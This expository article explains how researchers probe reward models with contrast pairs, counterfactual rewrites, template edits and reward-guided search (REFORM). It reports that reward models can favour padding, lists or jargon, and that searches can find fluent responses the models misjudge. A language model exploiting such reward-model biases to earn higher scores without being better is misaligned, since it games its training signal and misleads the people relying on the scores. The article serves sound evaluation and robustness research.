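# Contrastive and counterfactual examples for probing the decision boundaries of reward models

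## What does a reward model decide, and where is its decision boundary?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers intend the score to predict which of several responses people would prefer. Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use the scores to pick the best of several finished responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares the reward model to the environment that supplies rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers train the reward model on human preference data.

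Faults in the score therefore pass into the language model. If padding raises the score, training tends to produce padded answers. But the score alone doesn't show whether a response did well because it was right or because it was long. One way to find out is to change the response in a controlled way and see how its score changes, or whether it still beats a rival response. Interpreting the result correctly requires knowing where the scores come from.

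### Training on comparisons

For each prompt in the training data, a language model writes two responses and a person marks the better one. The marked response is the "chosen" one and the other is the "rejected" one. The person usually gives no score at all, so developers need a rule that connects choices to scores. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks item 1 over item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives the usual form, for a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂:

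P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of zero gives a probability of one half, and a large positive margin gives a probability close to one.

The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number, the score. Training adjusts the network to make −log σ(margin) small on average, where the margin is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. This loss is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 and about 3.05 when it trails by 3, so pairs that the network ranks incorrectly influence training the most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the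 procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It also warns that the formula, though useful because it gives a simple loss, does not capture every source of variation in what people prefer.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one medical question and subtracting 3 from the score of every response to one request for a poem would therefore leave every predicted preference unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities and lead to the same best language model under the usual form of RLHF, which penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. Scores of 2.1 on one prompt and 1.4 on another therefore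 do not show that the first response is better, and a high score on its own does not show that a response is good.

Even within a prompt, the training data support some score differences better than others. In the classical setting, with a fixed list of items, the data determine the scores up to a constant only if chains of wins and losses connect every item to every other. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends this idea to reward models, where almost every response is new and the network has to generalise from similar ones. There, comparisons are meaningful between items that similar training comparisons connect. The network returns a score for any text, so when a test uses an edited response unlike any in the training comparisons, the margin may reflect little more than how the network extrapolates.

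### The boundary between two responses

A reward model decides which of two responses to the same prompt ranks higher by comparing their scores. It does not classify single responses as good or bad, so it has no boundary between those classes. Its decision boundary is the set of comparisons where the margin, the difference between the two scores, is zero and the predicted preference flips. For a fixed prompt and a fixed rival response, the boundary is the set of responses that score the same as the rival.

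Suppose a reward model gives two responses to the same prompt scores of 2.1 and 1.4. The margin is 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67, so the model predicts that roughly two people in three would prefer the first response. An edit to the first response, perhaps removing a specific figure, then lowers its score to 1.0. This moves the comparison across the decision boundary: the margin becomes −0.4, the probability falls to about 0.40, and the model now ranks the second response higher.

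The edit caused the 1.1-point drop, but the change in preference also depended on the rival's score. Against a rival that scored 0.8, the first response would still have won by 0.2 after the same edit. Researchers who record only whether the preference changed will get different results from the same edit when they pair it with stronger or weaker rivals. Recording the change in score avoids this problem, but that number has no natural unit beyond its effect on a probability.

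Text also changes in discrete steps, and two different texts rarely get the same score, so an edit can cross the boundary but rarely lands exactly on it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in text classification. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, they defined a decision boundary as the division of all possible inputs into labels, and a local boundary as the part of that division within a small distance of a chosen input. The definition also applies to comparisons between responses. A tester keeps the prompt and one response fixed, makes small changes to the other response, and records which response the reward model prefers each time.

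Some developers use a general language model as the judge instead of using scores. The judge receives instructions, the prompt and both responses at once and returns a verdict, so there is usually no margin to measure, and the verdict may depend on which response comes first.

### Contrast pairs and the two meanings of "counterfactual"

An attribute is any describable property of a response, such as its length, correctness or amount of flattery. A contrast pair consists of two responses to one prompt, built to differ in a chosen attribute. If they differ in as little else as possible, they form a minimal pair. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a question about the benefits of exercise. The plain response reads "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." In the version with more jargon, physical activity promotes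 "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The two make roughly the same claims, so the pair contrasts in jargon, but it is not quite minimal because the version with more jargon has fifteen words and the plain one has nine.

A counterfactual response is the response exactly as it would be if only the chosen attribute were different. The real rewrites in such pairs approximate it. An edit to one response that reverses the model's preference, as in the worked example, produces a preference flip. An edited response that leaves the preference unchanged is a semifactual. If the edit in the example had lowered the score only to 1.6, the margin would have been 0.2 and the probability about 0.55, so the edited response would have been a semifactual.

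Two research traditions use the word "counterfactual" differently. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, trace both uses to an if-then statement whose "if" part is not true. In causal inference, the researcher chooses the "if" and wants to know the "then". In explainable AI, the researcher fixes the "then" as a different output and looks for an "if" that would produce it. In the paper's recruitment example, a causal question is whether race affects the chance of an interview, while an explanation tells a rejected applicant that they would have been invited if their résumé had listed Python. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) gives the usual formal definition of the explainable AI kind, which is the input nearest to the original that the model assigns to a different class.

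Both meanings of "counterfactual" appear in work on reward models. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, treat each comparison as a two-way classification and reserve the word for an edited response that flips the preference. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use it for a response that differs only in the attribute under study, whether or not the preference flips, because they want to measure the average change in score that the attribute causes. They explicitly say that their question differs from the one Jiang and colleagues ask.

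Suppose a rewriter makes a response less polite but also accidentally fixes its spelling, and the preference flips. The edited response is a valid counterfactual in Jiang and colleagues' sense because the preference flipped, but a faulty one in Reber and colleagues' sense because the spelling also changed, so the change in score no longer measures the effect of politeness alone.

Reward models are in one respect easier to study than the usual subjects of causal inference. A doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug. But the survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that when the thing under study is a model, the predictor is itself the causal system, and a researcher can run it on as many versions of an input as necessary. For a reward model, the difficulty is writing the counterfactual response, since scoring it takes only a moment.

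### The boundary people would draw

A preference flip can be correct. If an edit introduces a dangerous error into medical advice, people would change their preference, and a good reward model should too. The model's decision boundary should therefore be distinguished from the one people would draw on the same comparisons. An edit can cross only the model's boundary, as when padding a response makes the model prefer it although readers still prefer the other. If an edit changes people's preference but not the model's, the model is insensitive to something that matters to people.

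Research on text classifiers has separate names for these situations. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), an adversarial example changes the model's output while the correct label stays the same, whereas in a counterfactual example the correct label changes too. Readers mostly agree on whether a film review is favourable, but with preferences there is often no single correct answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three people about each pair they checked and took the majority vote, which gives a usable reference but hides how close the vote was. It is better to treat the human boundary as a band in which people disagree, and to count a model's error as milder when its output contradicts a two-to-one majority than when it contradicts a unanimous vote.

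The ordinary way to compare the two boundaries is to collect pairs with known human preferences and count how often the reward model agrees. This accuracy is worth knowing, but it cannot show which feature the model used. Suppose a model's score depends on two attributes only:

score = a × correctness + b × length

Suppose also that the correct response is the longer one in every test pair, and that people prefer it because it is correct. Then any model whose weights a and b are not negative, and not both zero, picks the preferred response every time. A model with a = 0, which scores responses only by length, is as accurate as a model with b = 0, which scores them only by correctness. If the correct response were the shorter one in 10 pairs out of 100, the length model would still reach 90 per cent. Padding a single correct answer without adding content distinguishes the two models, because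 it raises the length model's score but leaves the correctness model's score unchanged.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that training labels also record which response won but not which quality decided it, so the model has to rely on patterns across many examples. If a large share of the preferred responses are detailed or polite, the model may give more weight to detail or politeness everywhere, even on prompts where neither helps. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such patterns in 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one response had list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time, so a rule that always picked the response with the list would have matched their choices just as often. The lists may have helped the reader in many of those comparisons, but the labels alone cannot show whether they did.

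### Where the method came from

Linguists have long used minimal pairs to isolate a single difference. In phonology, a minimal pair is two words with different meanings that differ in only one sound, such as "pat" and "bat". The pair shows that swapping those two sounds can change a word's meaning in that language. Gardner and colleagues trace the term to Kenneth Pike's work in 1946.

Researchers in language processing took up the idea on a larger scale around 2019, after finding that classifiers could reach high test accuracy with very simple rules. One standard task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, report that a classifier trained on the second sentences alone got about 69 per cent of the pairs right, compared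 with about a third for guessing. The classifier could do this because the people who wrote the sentences had left traces of the answer in their wording.

Kaushik and colleagues responded by paying crowd workers to revise film reviews so that negative reviews became positive and positive ones negative, with instructions to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. A neural classifier trained on the original reviews classified 79.3 per cent of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7 per cent of the revised ones, little better than chance. When trained on both kinds, it reached 81.7 per cent on the originals and 92.0 per cent on the revisions. BERT, a larger model already trained on a great deal of other text, lost much less accuracy on the revised reviews. They also defined the loosely used term "spurious" in causal terms. A feature such as a film's genre is spuriously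 linked to the label if changing it would not change the correct label. In reward modelling, a spurious feature is one that is correlated with preferred responses in the training data but does not make a response better.

Gardner and colleagues used the same kind of edit to test models. For ten existing datasets, researchers who knew the task well slightly altered items from the test set, usually so that the correct answer changed. A group of these close variants is called a contrast set. Models at or near the best of the time scored lower on the variants in all ten datasets, with drops ranging from 4.6 points on a dataset of arguments for and against claims to 25.7 on a reading-comprehension dataset. To check whether the variants were simply harder, the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, with nobody answering items they had written. On film reviews, the human score fell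 from 94.3 to 93.9, while the model's fell from 93.8 to 84.2. On one reading-comprehension dataset, the human score fell by 6.8 points, which suggests that difficulty explains part of the models' drop in some cases.

A contrast set can show that a model's boundary is in the wrong place, but not that it is in the right place, because nobody can write and label every variant near an item, and the model may fail on a missing one. Gardner and colleagues make this point about their own method, and it also applies to contrast pairs given to a reward model.

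Most edits in a contrast set change the correct answer, so a sound classifier should change its output. Many tests of reward models instead alter something that should matter little, such as list formatting, and a sound model should mostly keep its preference. Gardner and colleagues advised experts to write the variants by hand, at one to three minutes each for most datasets, because a program that could change a text's correct answer would already need to be able to do the task. Language models have since become capable of much of that work, and both Jiang and colleagues and Reber and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for the rewriting.

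## How are the contrasting responses made?

Ideally, the two responses in a pair would differ in only one attribute, but no method achieves this reliably. People, programs and language models each keep some features of a response fixed and change others by accident. The possible explanations for a difference in score depend on which features changed.

### Edits by people

Human editors understand what they are changing. The crowd workers who revised film reviews for Kaushik and colleagues could reread a review and repair any sentence that no longer fitted. Jiang and colleagues use a language model instead, but they point readers to a 2023 study by Sen and colleagues on edits for detecting harmful language. Its title begins "People make better edits". But human editors also have habits that can affect the examples. In Kaushik and colleagues' sentence pairs, the writers' wording gave away the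 answers. Two editors may also take "less polite" to mean different things.

Time is the larger obstacle to writing the edits by hand. Jiang and colleagues needed 15 edits of each response, or 30 for every comparison, and tested 150 comparisons from each dataset. Gardner and colleagues reported that their experts took one to three minutes per edit. At that pace, one person would need between 75 and 225 hours for a single dataset. But Gardner and colleagues' experts were editing fairly short texts, and responses in one of Jiang and colleagues' datasets run to about 800 words.

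### Templates and programs

A program can make the same change to thousands of responses and leave every other character alone. To add hedging, for example, a tester could put "I may be wrong, but" in front of every answer. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) collects 28 transformations, many of this kind. Some put ten quotation marks on each side of a text or add spaces around punctuation. Others rename the variables in Python code without changing how it runs.

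One of their edits uses an accidental pattern in RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Every correct answer to its maths problems appears in a typeset box, and every incorrect one follows the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats leaves the reasoning and the final number unchanged, yet it could lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95 per cent to 73. Because the edit changes only the format, the drop has few other possible explanations.

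An edit can change a response's quality even when we control exactly which characters change, though. Adding ten quotation marks leaves the meaning intact but looks careless, so a lower score may be fair. Wu and colleagues therefore usually edit both responses and check only whether the model still ranks them in the same order. This is a sound way to test robustness, but it cannot measure how much the quotation marks lower a score, because an equal drop in both scores leaves the margin between them unchanged.

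Programs that alter words are less certain to preserve meaning. Wu and colleagues also delete a random word, or translate a text into Spanish and back five times. After either edit, they use a sentence encoder (a network that represents meaning as a list of numbers) to compare the old and new texts, and try again if the similarity is below 0.7. A long answer could still pass this check after losing the word "not", which can reverse its meaning.

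Templates also require an attribute that appears in only one place. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses maths problems in which the misleading feature is a single sentence stating an opinion, which the researchers can replace or remove exactly. In the paper's texts about occupations, the feature is a person's gender, which shows in pronouns, nouns, honorifics, first names and e-mail addresses. For those texts, the researchers used Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, instead.

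### Rewriting by a language model

Tone, level of detail and helpfulness are spread throughout a response, so researchers often ask a language model to change them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses rewrites that change one attribute and alter the others as little as possible. These rewrites approximate an ideal counterfactual response, in which changing the attribute also changes anything it causally affects.

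Adding evidence to an answer normally makes it longer. The extra words are part of the intended change if the tester wants to know how adding evidence affects the score in ordinary use, but they are an off-target change if the tester wants to measure the effect of evidence at a fixed length. In that case, the rewriter has to cut words elsewhere.

Rewriters can also remove an attribute. *DynaCF* (2026) keeps the prompt and the rejected response fixed and rewrites the chosen response to neutralise its formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases while preserving its content. It computes a sensitivity score from the change in margin and any preference flip, and sets the score to zero when it has no valid rewrite. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the reward model is stable on that pair or that the method had no valid rewrite to test.

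Jiang and colleagues use GPT-4o to edit the responses in two steps. First, they give it the question, both responses and their scores, and ask which words in one response are relevant to each of 15 attributes, such as correctness, clarity, neutrality and verbosity. Then, for each attribute, they give it the definition and the words it found, and ask for a rewrite that mainly changes those words. The rewrite must make the higher-scoring response worse on that attribute, or the lower-scoring response better, because these edits are the most likely to reverse the reward model's ranking.

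Some of the results are very close to minimal pairs. For example, when a response amounted to "What do you mean?" and the attribute was appropriateness, GPT-4o often just inserted "the hell". But the same prompt also includes an instruction to make the edited response better or worse overall than the competing response. A rewriter that follows this instruction may change anything that affects quality, and the words from the first step limit the location of its edits more than their content.

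He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, tie the edit more tightly to the text. In place of broad attributes they use one-sentence descriptions of a behaviour, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context." Their procedure has three stages:

1. A language model reads the higher-scoring and the lower-scoring response and marks the behaviour as present or absent in each. It copies out, word for word, up to five phrases from each response as evidence, none longer than five words.
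2. The researchers keep the behaviour only if it is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the other.
3. The language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, working around the copied phrases. It may edit elsewhere only where the change requires it. The instructions forbid correcting mistakes or adding facts, and allow the model to return nothing if no suitable edit exists.

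He and colleagues compared this anchored procedure with a plain request to add or remove the behaviour, using 50 response pairs. Two language models graded the rewrites from 1 to 10 for making the intended change and little else. For removals, the two judges gave the anchored procedure average scores of 9.32 and 9.19, and the plain request 7.97 and 8.43. For additions, the gap was at most 0.22 points, perhaps because a missing behaviour often leaves no phrase to anchor on. The anchored procedure also discards unsuitable behaviours before rewriting, so part of its lead may come from easier tasks. In addition, one of the judges, GPT-5-mini, was grading its own rewrites.

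Even a highly rated procedure can make unintended changes. In one of He and colleagues' published examples, the user asks "Why are waves always on land?", and the behaviour to add was an invitation to say which type of wave the user meant. The lower-scoring response ended with an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon, which the rewriter replaced with the invitation. The score rose by 2.47. Deleting a similar one-sentence invitation from the higher-scoring response lowered its score by only 0.31. The two responses differ in other ways, so the effects need not match, but some of the larger change may come from removing the irrelevant question.

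### One response along three attributes

He and colleagues also show a very short response rewritten in several directions. The user says a model's accuracy was 68 per cent and should be around 70 per cent after an update, with runs varying by about 2 percentage points. The user asks what to expect, and the original response is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

| Attribute to increase | Rewritten response | What else changes |
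|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | "You should expect around 70% accuracy." | Little, though "should" can also sound like advice |
| Polished style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%." | Nine words instead of six, and "may" sounds less certain than "can" |
| Precise statement of uncertainty | The original, plus a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate | Twenty words instead of six, and a figure that nothing in the question supports |

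If the polished version scored lower, the cause could be the style or the weaker verb. The version with the confidence figure asserts something the writer could not know, which ought to count against it. A reward model that marked it down might therefore be penalising the invented figure rather than stated uncertainty in general. These side effects are easy to see in short responses, but an 800-word answer can hide many more of them. Testers therefore need to check what each edit changed. Reber and colleagues rewrite responses twice so that the rewriter's habits affect both sides of the comparison.

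### The wording of the instruction

An instruction to make a response "more helpful" is ambiguous. The rewriter could add detail, answer a question that the original declined, or adopt a warmer tone. Each of these changes a different attribute, but the tester would record them all as helpfulness. Jiang and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by defining helpfulness as whether a response addresses the points raised in the question, and informativeness as whether it provides informative knowledge. The two still overlap, since a response that addresses another point usually provides more knowledge too.

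Some definitions don't specify which way to change the response. The definition of verbosity, for example, covers both how many relevant details a response includes and whether it is too long, so GPT-4o could make a response "worse" by padding it or by removing relevant details. If it lengthens some responses and shortens others, a reward model that strongly favours length could show an average effect near zero.

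Making a response "better" on one attribute can also conflict with what readers would want. For a question about betting on dog fights, GPT-4o had to make the rejected response more direct, so it added detail on how to spot a winning dog. The new response was more direct but also more harmful. If the reward model's preference flipped after this edit, we could conclude little about the effect of directness without reading the text.

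Other tests use instructions that deliberately change two things at once. PreferenceHack, a benchmark in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), tests whether reward models favour long, list-formatted or positive responses, using variants written by GPT-4o-mini. Its instructions include a request for "a bullet-list style that sounds plausible but gives no real help". Such pairs can show whether a reward model prefers formatting to substance, but not how much it favours a list when the content stays the same, because usefulness changes along with the format.

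Concrete descriptions, like those He and colleagues use, reduce the ambiguity but narrow the result. For example, a finding about answering before giving context covers one way of being helpful and may not apply to others.

### Closeness, diversity and fluency

To learn about the decision boundary near a given comparison, a tester needs edits that stay close to the original response, differ from one another and read as normal text. These aims conflict. If two edits are each within ten word changes of the original, they are at most twenty changes apart, so keeping edits close to the original also limits how much they can differ from one another. Replacing words at random would produce many different texts close to the original, but most would be broken sentences, and a reward model's scores for those may be no guide to how it treats real responses.

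Early generators gave little control over the balance. Around 2020, researchers used small language models to insert, delete and replace words. Polyjuice, from 2021, was a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to write variants of a sentence. Jiang and colleagues adapted it as a baseline for their own method. On a dataset about harmful requests, Polyjuice's edits were more varied than theirs (0.49 against 0.31) but almost twice as far from the originals in meaning (0.69 against 0.36). Their method also flipped the preference from both sides far more often, but it had an advantage because neither Polyjuice nor a second baseline of random GPT-4o rewrites had instructions to improve the losing response.

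They then varied only the sentence in their prompt that limits where GPT-4o may edit. The table gives the results on the same dataset. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which both responses had at least one edit that flipped the preference, and the share in which both had at least one that did not.

| Limit on the edit | Distance in words | Distance in meaning | Diversity | Flip found | Non-flip found |
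|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the listed words | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 49% | 86% |
| Centre changes on the listed words | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 68% | 90% |
| No limit | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 64% | 55% |

The strictest wording keeps edits close but makes them alike, and fewer of them reach the boundary. Removing the limit makes edits more distant but no more diverse. The gap between 68 and 64 per cent is too small to be meaningful, since both figures varied by more than ten points across random samples. Removing the limit more clearly reduces the number of edits that leave the preference unchanged. The drop was extreme on a dataset about helpfulness, where only 13 per cent of comparisons had such an edit for both responses without a limit, against 74 per cent with the centred wording. In the other 87 per cent, all 15 rewrites of at least one response flipped the preference, and edits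 so far beyond the boundary give little idea of where it is.

### Matched pairs

Instead of editing a response, a tester can pair two existing responses to the same prompt that differ in the chosen attribute but match on length, format and whatever else the tester measures. This keeps a rewriter's habits out of the texts. However, matching controls only for what the tester measured, and suitable pairs soon run out. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, so 2,500 comparisons would average fewer than three per combination.

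Researchers who generate new pairs can match the responses during generation. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models trained on harmful preferences, the researchers set the length and amount of hedging for each batch of responses before generating them. The chosen and rejected responses in both harmful training sets were balanced on these two attributes.

The study's control set, in which the politer response won, was not matched in this way. The politer responses were 29 per cent longer and had 37 per cent more hedging words, so a test for politeness that used these pairs would also have tested for hedging. The politer response contained an exclamation mark in 41 per cent of the pairs, and the other response never did. Training on these pairs raised the correlation between a reward model's margin and the difference in hedging from 0.07 to 0.26.

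### Search guided by the reward model

In all of these methods, someone decides what to vary before the reward model scores anything. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, which instead uses the scores to guide the writing. It looks for two kinds of failure: a good response that scores below the rejected response to the same prompt, and a bad response that scores above the chosen one.

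To find a good response with a low score, they start with a language model already trained to behave well and let it write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step they take the k tokens that the language model considers most likely, attach each to the text so far and have the reward model score the result. They then pick the token that minimises

r(x, text so far + token) − α · log π(token | x, text so far)

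Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the language model gives the token, and α sets how much fluency counts. The search picks the token with the lowest total. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 and leads to a score of 1.2, and another has a probability of 0.1 and leads to a score of 0.3. With α at 0.5, the totals are about 1.55 and 1.45, so the search picks the less likely token because of its low score. With α at 1, they are about 1.89 and 2.60, so it picks the more likely one. The 2025 paper prints a plus sign before α, which would favour unlikely tokens. A 2026 workshop version by Pathmanathan and Huang has the minus sign that the stated purpose requires.

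To produce bad responses with high scores, they reverse the search and use a language model trained on flipped preferences. Both searches score partial responses with a reward model trained on complete ones. They acknowledge that this is imperfect in theory but say it works in practice. In the paper's example, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the search produces a refusal with "DANGEROUS" and "BOMB" in capitals, a good response that the reward model scores low.

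Pathmanathan and Huang tested the method on two datasets about helpfulness and safety. Two other language models judged whether each variant was still good or bad as intended. REFORM was better at finding wrongly scored good responses than random rewriting or prompting in the style of Jiang and colleagues, and about as good at finding wrongly scored bad ones. The comparison on good responses is somewhat uneven, because Jiang and colleagues' published prompt is an instruction to write a worse version of the preferred response, which is a poor way to look for good responses with low scores. Each method also had only one attempt per test example.

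They then added corrected failures for 5 per cent of the training pairs, retrained the reward model, and measured how much accuracy it lost when responses were padded, repetitive, misspelt or partly capitalised. The workshop version reports that robustness improved by 35 to 45 per cent on average, although resistance to capitals fell slightly. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 on the other, a loss of three and nine pairs respectively out of 512.

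An attribute rewrite measures how much a named feature changes the reward model's score, so it needs an original response to compare with and as few other changes as possible. A REFORM search looks for a fluent response of a known kind that the reward model misjudges. It writes that response from scratch, so there is no minimal pair and no way to tell which of the response's many features lowered the score. The failures it finds also don't show how often the model misjudges ordinary responses in the same way, because the search picked each token for its effect on the score.

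In exchange, the search can find features that nobody listed. With reward models built on Qwen, a family of language models, it found failures that exploited a weakness in handling several languages. Such failures did not appear with models built on Mistral 7B. Pathmanathan and Huang say that their method finds failures but not the reasons for them. To look for a reason, a tester could use a program to add a recurring feature of the failures, such as the capitals, to ordinary responses and measure the change in score.

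## What does a preference flip explain about a single decision?

When an edit reverses a reward model's preference, the edited attribute looks like the reason for the original preference. Jiang and colleagues base their method on this inference. To explain why a reward model ranked one response above another, they collect edits that would have changed the ranking and edits that would not. Researchers in explainable AI call this kind of explanation contrastive.

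### From single edits to a profile

The method starts with a prompt and two responses that a reward model has ranked. GPT-4o writes 15 worse versions of the higher-scoring response and 15 better versions of the lower-scoring one, using the two-step prompt described above. Each version targets one attribute: avoiding a direct answer, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity (whether the response touches on private information) or verbosity. The list came partly from GPT-4o, which read sample comparisons with their scores and suggested what might have caused the scores to differ. He et al., who later tested their own method against this one, object that a preset list can be too coarse and miss preferences outside it.

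The reward model then scores every edited response, and the researchers compare each score with that of the other original response. The preference flips if a worse version of the higher-scoring response loses more than the original margin, m, or if a better version of the lower-scoring response gains more than m. All other edits are semifactuals, including those that produce an exact tie.

Jiang and colleagues label an attribute strongly relevant to the decision if its edit flips the preference, and weakly relevant if it does not. To describe the model as a whole, they repeat the procedure on many comparisons and compute each attribute's preference flip rate, the share of comparisons in which its edit flips the preference. If making the higher-scoring response more harmful flips the preference in 60 of 200 comparisons, the flip rate for harmlessness is 30 per cent. They calculate separate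 rates for edits to the higher-scoring and the lower-scoring response, so a model has two sets of 15 rates on each dataset.

### How often the edits flipped a preference

They tested three small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Two of them, v1 and v2, have 0.4 billion parameters and the same architecture but different training data. The third has 1.4 billion parameters and builds on the language model Pythia. They drew 150 comparisons, in five random samples of 30, from each of three datasets of human preferences. Two are the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of an Anthropic collection, with responses of one or a few sentences. The other, HelpSteer2, has much longer responses, and they kept only its pairs in which one response had higher human ratings on all five rated qualities.

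The table gives the share of comparisons in which at least one edit flipped the preference. The figure in brackets is for the better of the two baselines, Polyjuice and unguided rewriting by GPT-4o. Only the unguided rewriting has results for HelpSteer2.

| Dataset | Higher-scoring response edited | Lower-scoring response edited | Flips found for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 76% (74%) | 85% (40%) | 69% (26%) |
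| Helpfulness | 81% (97%) | 98% (23%) | 80% (21%) |
| HelpSteer2 | 83% (86%) | 39% (5%) | 33% (4%) |

The advantage over the baselines comes almost entirely from the lower-scoring response, which the baselines were not instructed to improve. Unguided edits do about as well or better at making a good response lose, since many careless changes damage a text.

On HelpSteer2, even purposeful edits to the lower-scoring response mostly failed to flip the preference. The edits may have been too small for such long texts, since their average distance in meaning from the originals was 0.07, against 0.28 on the helpfulness data. Alternatively, the pairs may have had wide margins because the researchers had selected them for a clear difference in quality. The flip counts cannot separate these explanations.

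These figures also rest on a lenient criterion, because a comparison can count as a success even if only one of the 15 edits works and the other 14 attributes have no visible effect. Flips also do not depend on whether the model's original ranking was right. On the harmlessness data, the researchers found flips for both responses in 71 per cent of the comparisons that the models had ranked as people did, and in 67 per cent of those they had ranked the other way. On the other two datasets, flips were somewhat more common when the model was wrong, but the differences were smaller than the variation between samples.

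### A profile that matched the training data

For the profiles, Jiang and colleagues drew 500 comparisons from each dataset, kept those on which all three models had the same preference, and gave the models the same edited responses. They then ranked the 15 attributes by flip rate for each model and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones.

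When Jiang and colleagues edited the higher-scoring response in the harmlessness data, the rankings of v1 and the Pythia model agreed fairly well (0.68), but v2's ranking had little in common with v1's (0.16) or the Pythia model's (0.10). The edits that most often flipped v2's preference concerned harmlessness, avoiding a direct answer, sensitivity and neutrality. They report that v2 was the only one of the three models trained on this dataset, so they take the result as a check that the method works.

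The model cards support the contrast between v1 and v2. The card for v2, OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists Anthropic's preference data among the training sets, and the card for v1 does not. On validation pairs from Anthropic's data, v2 picked the human-preferred response 69.25 per cent of the time and v1 only 55.62 per cent, not far above chance. The contrast with the Pythia model is less certain, because that model may also have been trained on some of Anthropic's data. OpenAssistant's card for a larger Pythia reward model includes a tenth of that data in the training mix.

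The difference also appears only when the higher-scoring response is edited. When the researchers edited the lower-scoring response instead, v2's ranking agreed with the Pythia model's at 0.73, the closest match of any pair on that dataset. Even for a single model, the rankings from editing higher-scoring and lower-scoring responses had little in common, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.49. If each attribute had a fixed weight in the score, and the edits in both directions were equally large, the two rankings would be the same. A flip rate therefore describes the effect of making good responses worse, or poor ones better, on one attribute, and not the attribute's general importance to the model.

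### The same edit at two margins

Suppose making a response less polite always lowers its score by 0.5 points, and we compare that response separately with two others.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before the edit | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Margin after the edit | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Predicted preference before | 57% | 88% |
| Predicted preference after | 45% | 82% |
| Result | Flip | Semifactual |

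Politeness changes the score by 0.5 points in both comparisons, but the method labels it strongly relevant in one and weakly relevant in the other. The labels correctly indicate that only the narrow lead depended on those 0.5 points. However, a reader could easily mistake them for a measure of how much politeness affects the reward model's score, when they also depend on the size of the lead.

Even when averaged over many comparisons, the flip rate depends on the margins as well as on the size of an edit's effect. If half the comparisons in a dataset have a margin of 0.3 and half have a margin of 2.0, an edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 0.5 points has a flip rate of 50 per cent. An edit that lowers it by 1.9 points has the same flip rate, although its effect is almost four times as large. If every margin were 2.0, both rates would be zero.

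Margins can also make one model look more sensitive than another. When Jiang and colleagues edited the lower-scoring responses in HelpSteer2, the Pythia model had much higher flip rates than v1 and v2 on every attribute, and they describe it as more sensitive. But all 15 rates would also rise together if its margins were narrow compared with its usual changes in score, even if no particular attribute had more influence on its scores than on the other models' scores.

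Whether a preference flips depends on the size of the edit as much as on the margin. GPT-4o might make a response less clear by swapping a few words, but make it more harmful by adding a sentence that encourages a crime. A higher flip rate for harmlessness could then reflect the larger edit. GPT-4o also has instructions to make the edited response better or worse than the other response, so it may make larger changes when the two differ widely in quality. Larger changes would partly offset the effect of wide margins, but by an unknown amount.

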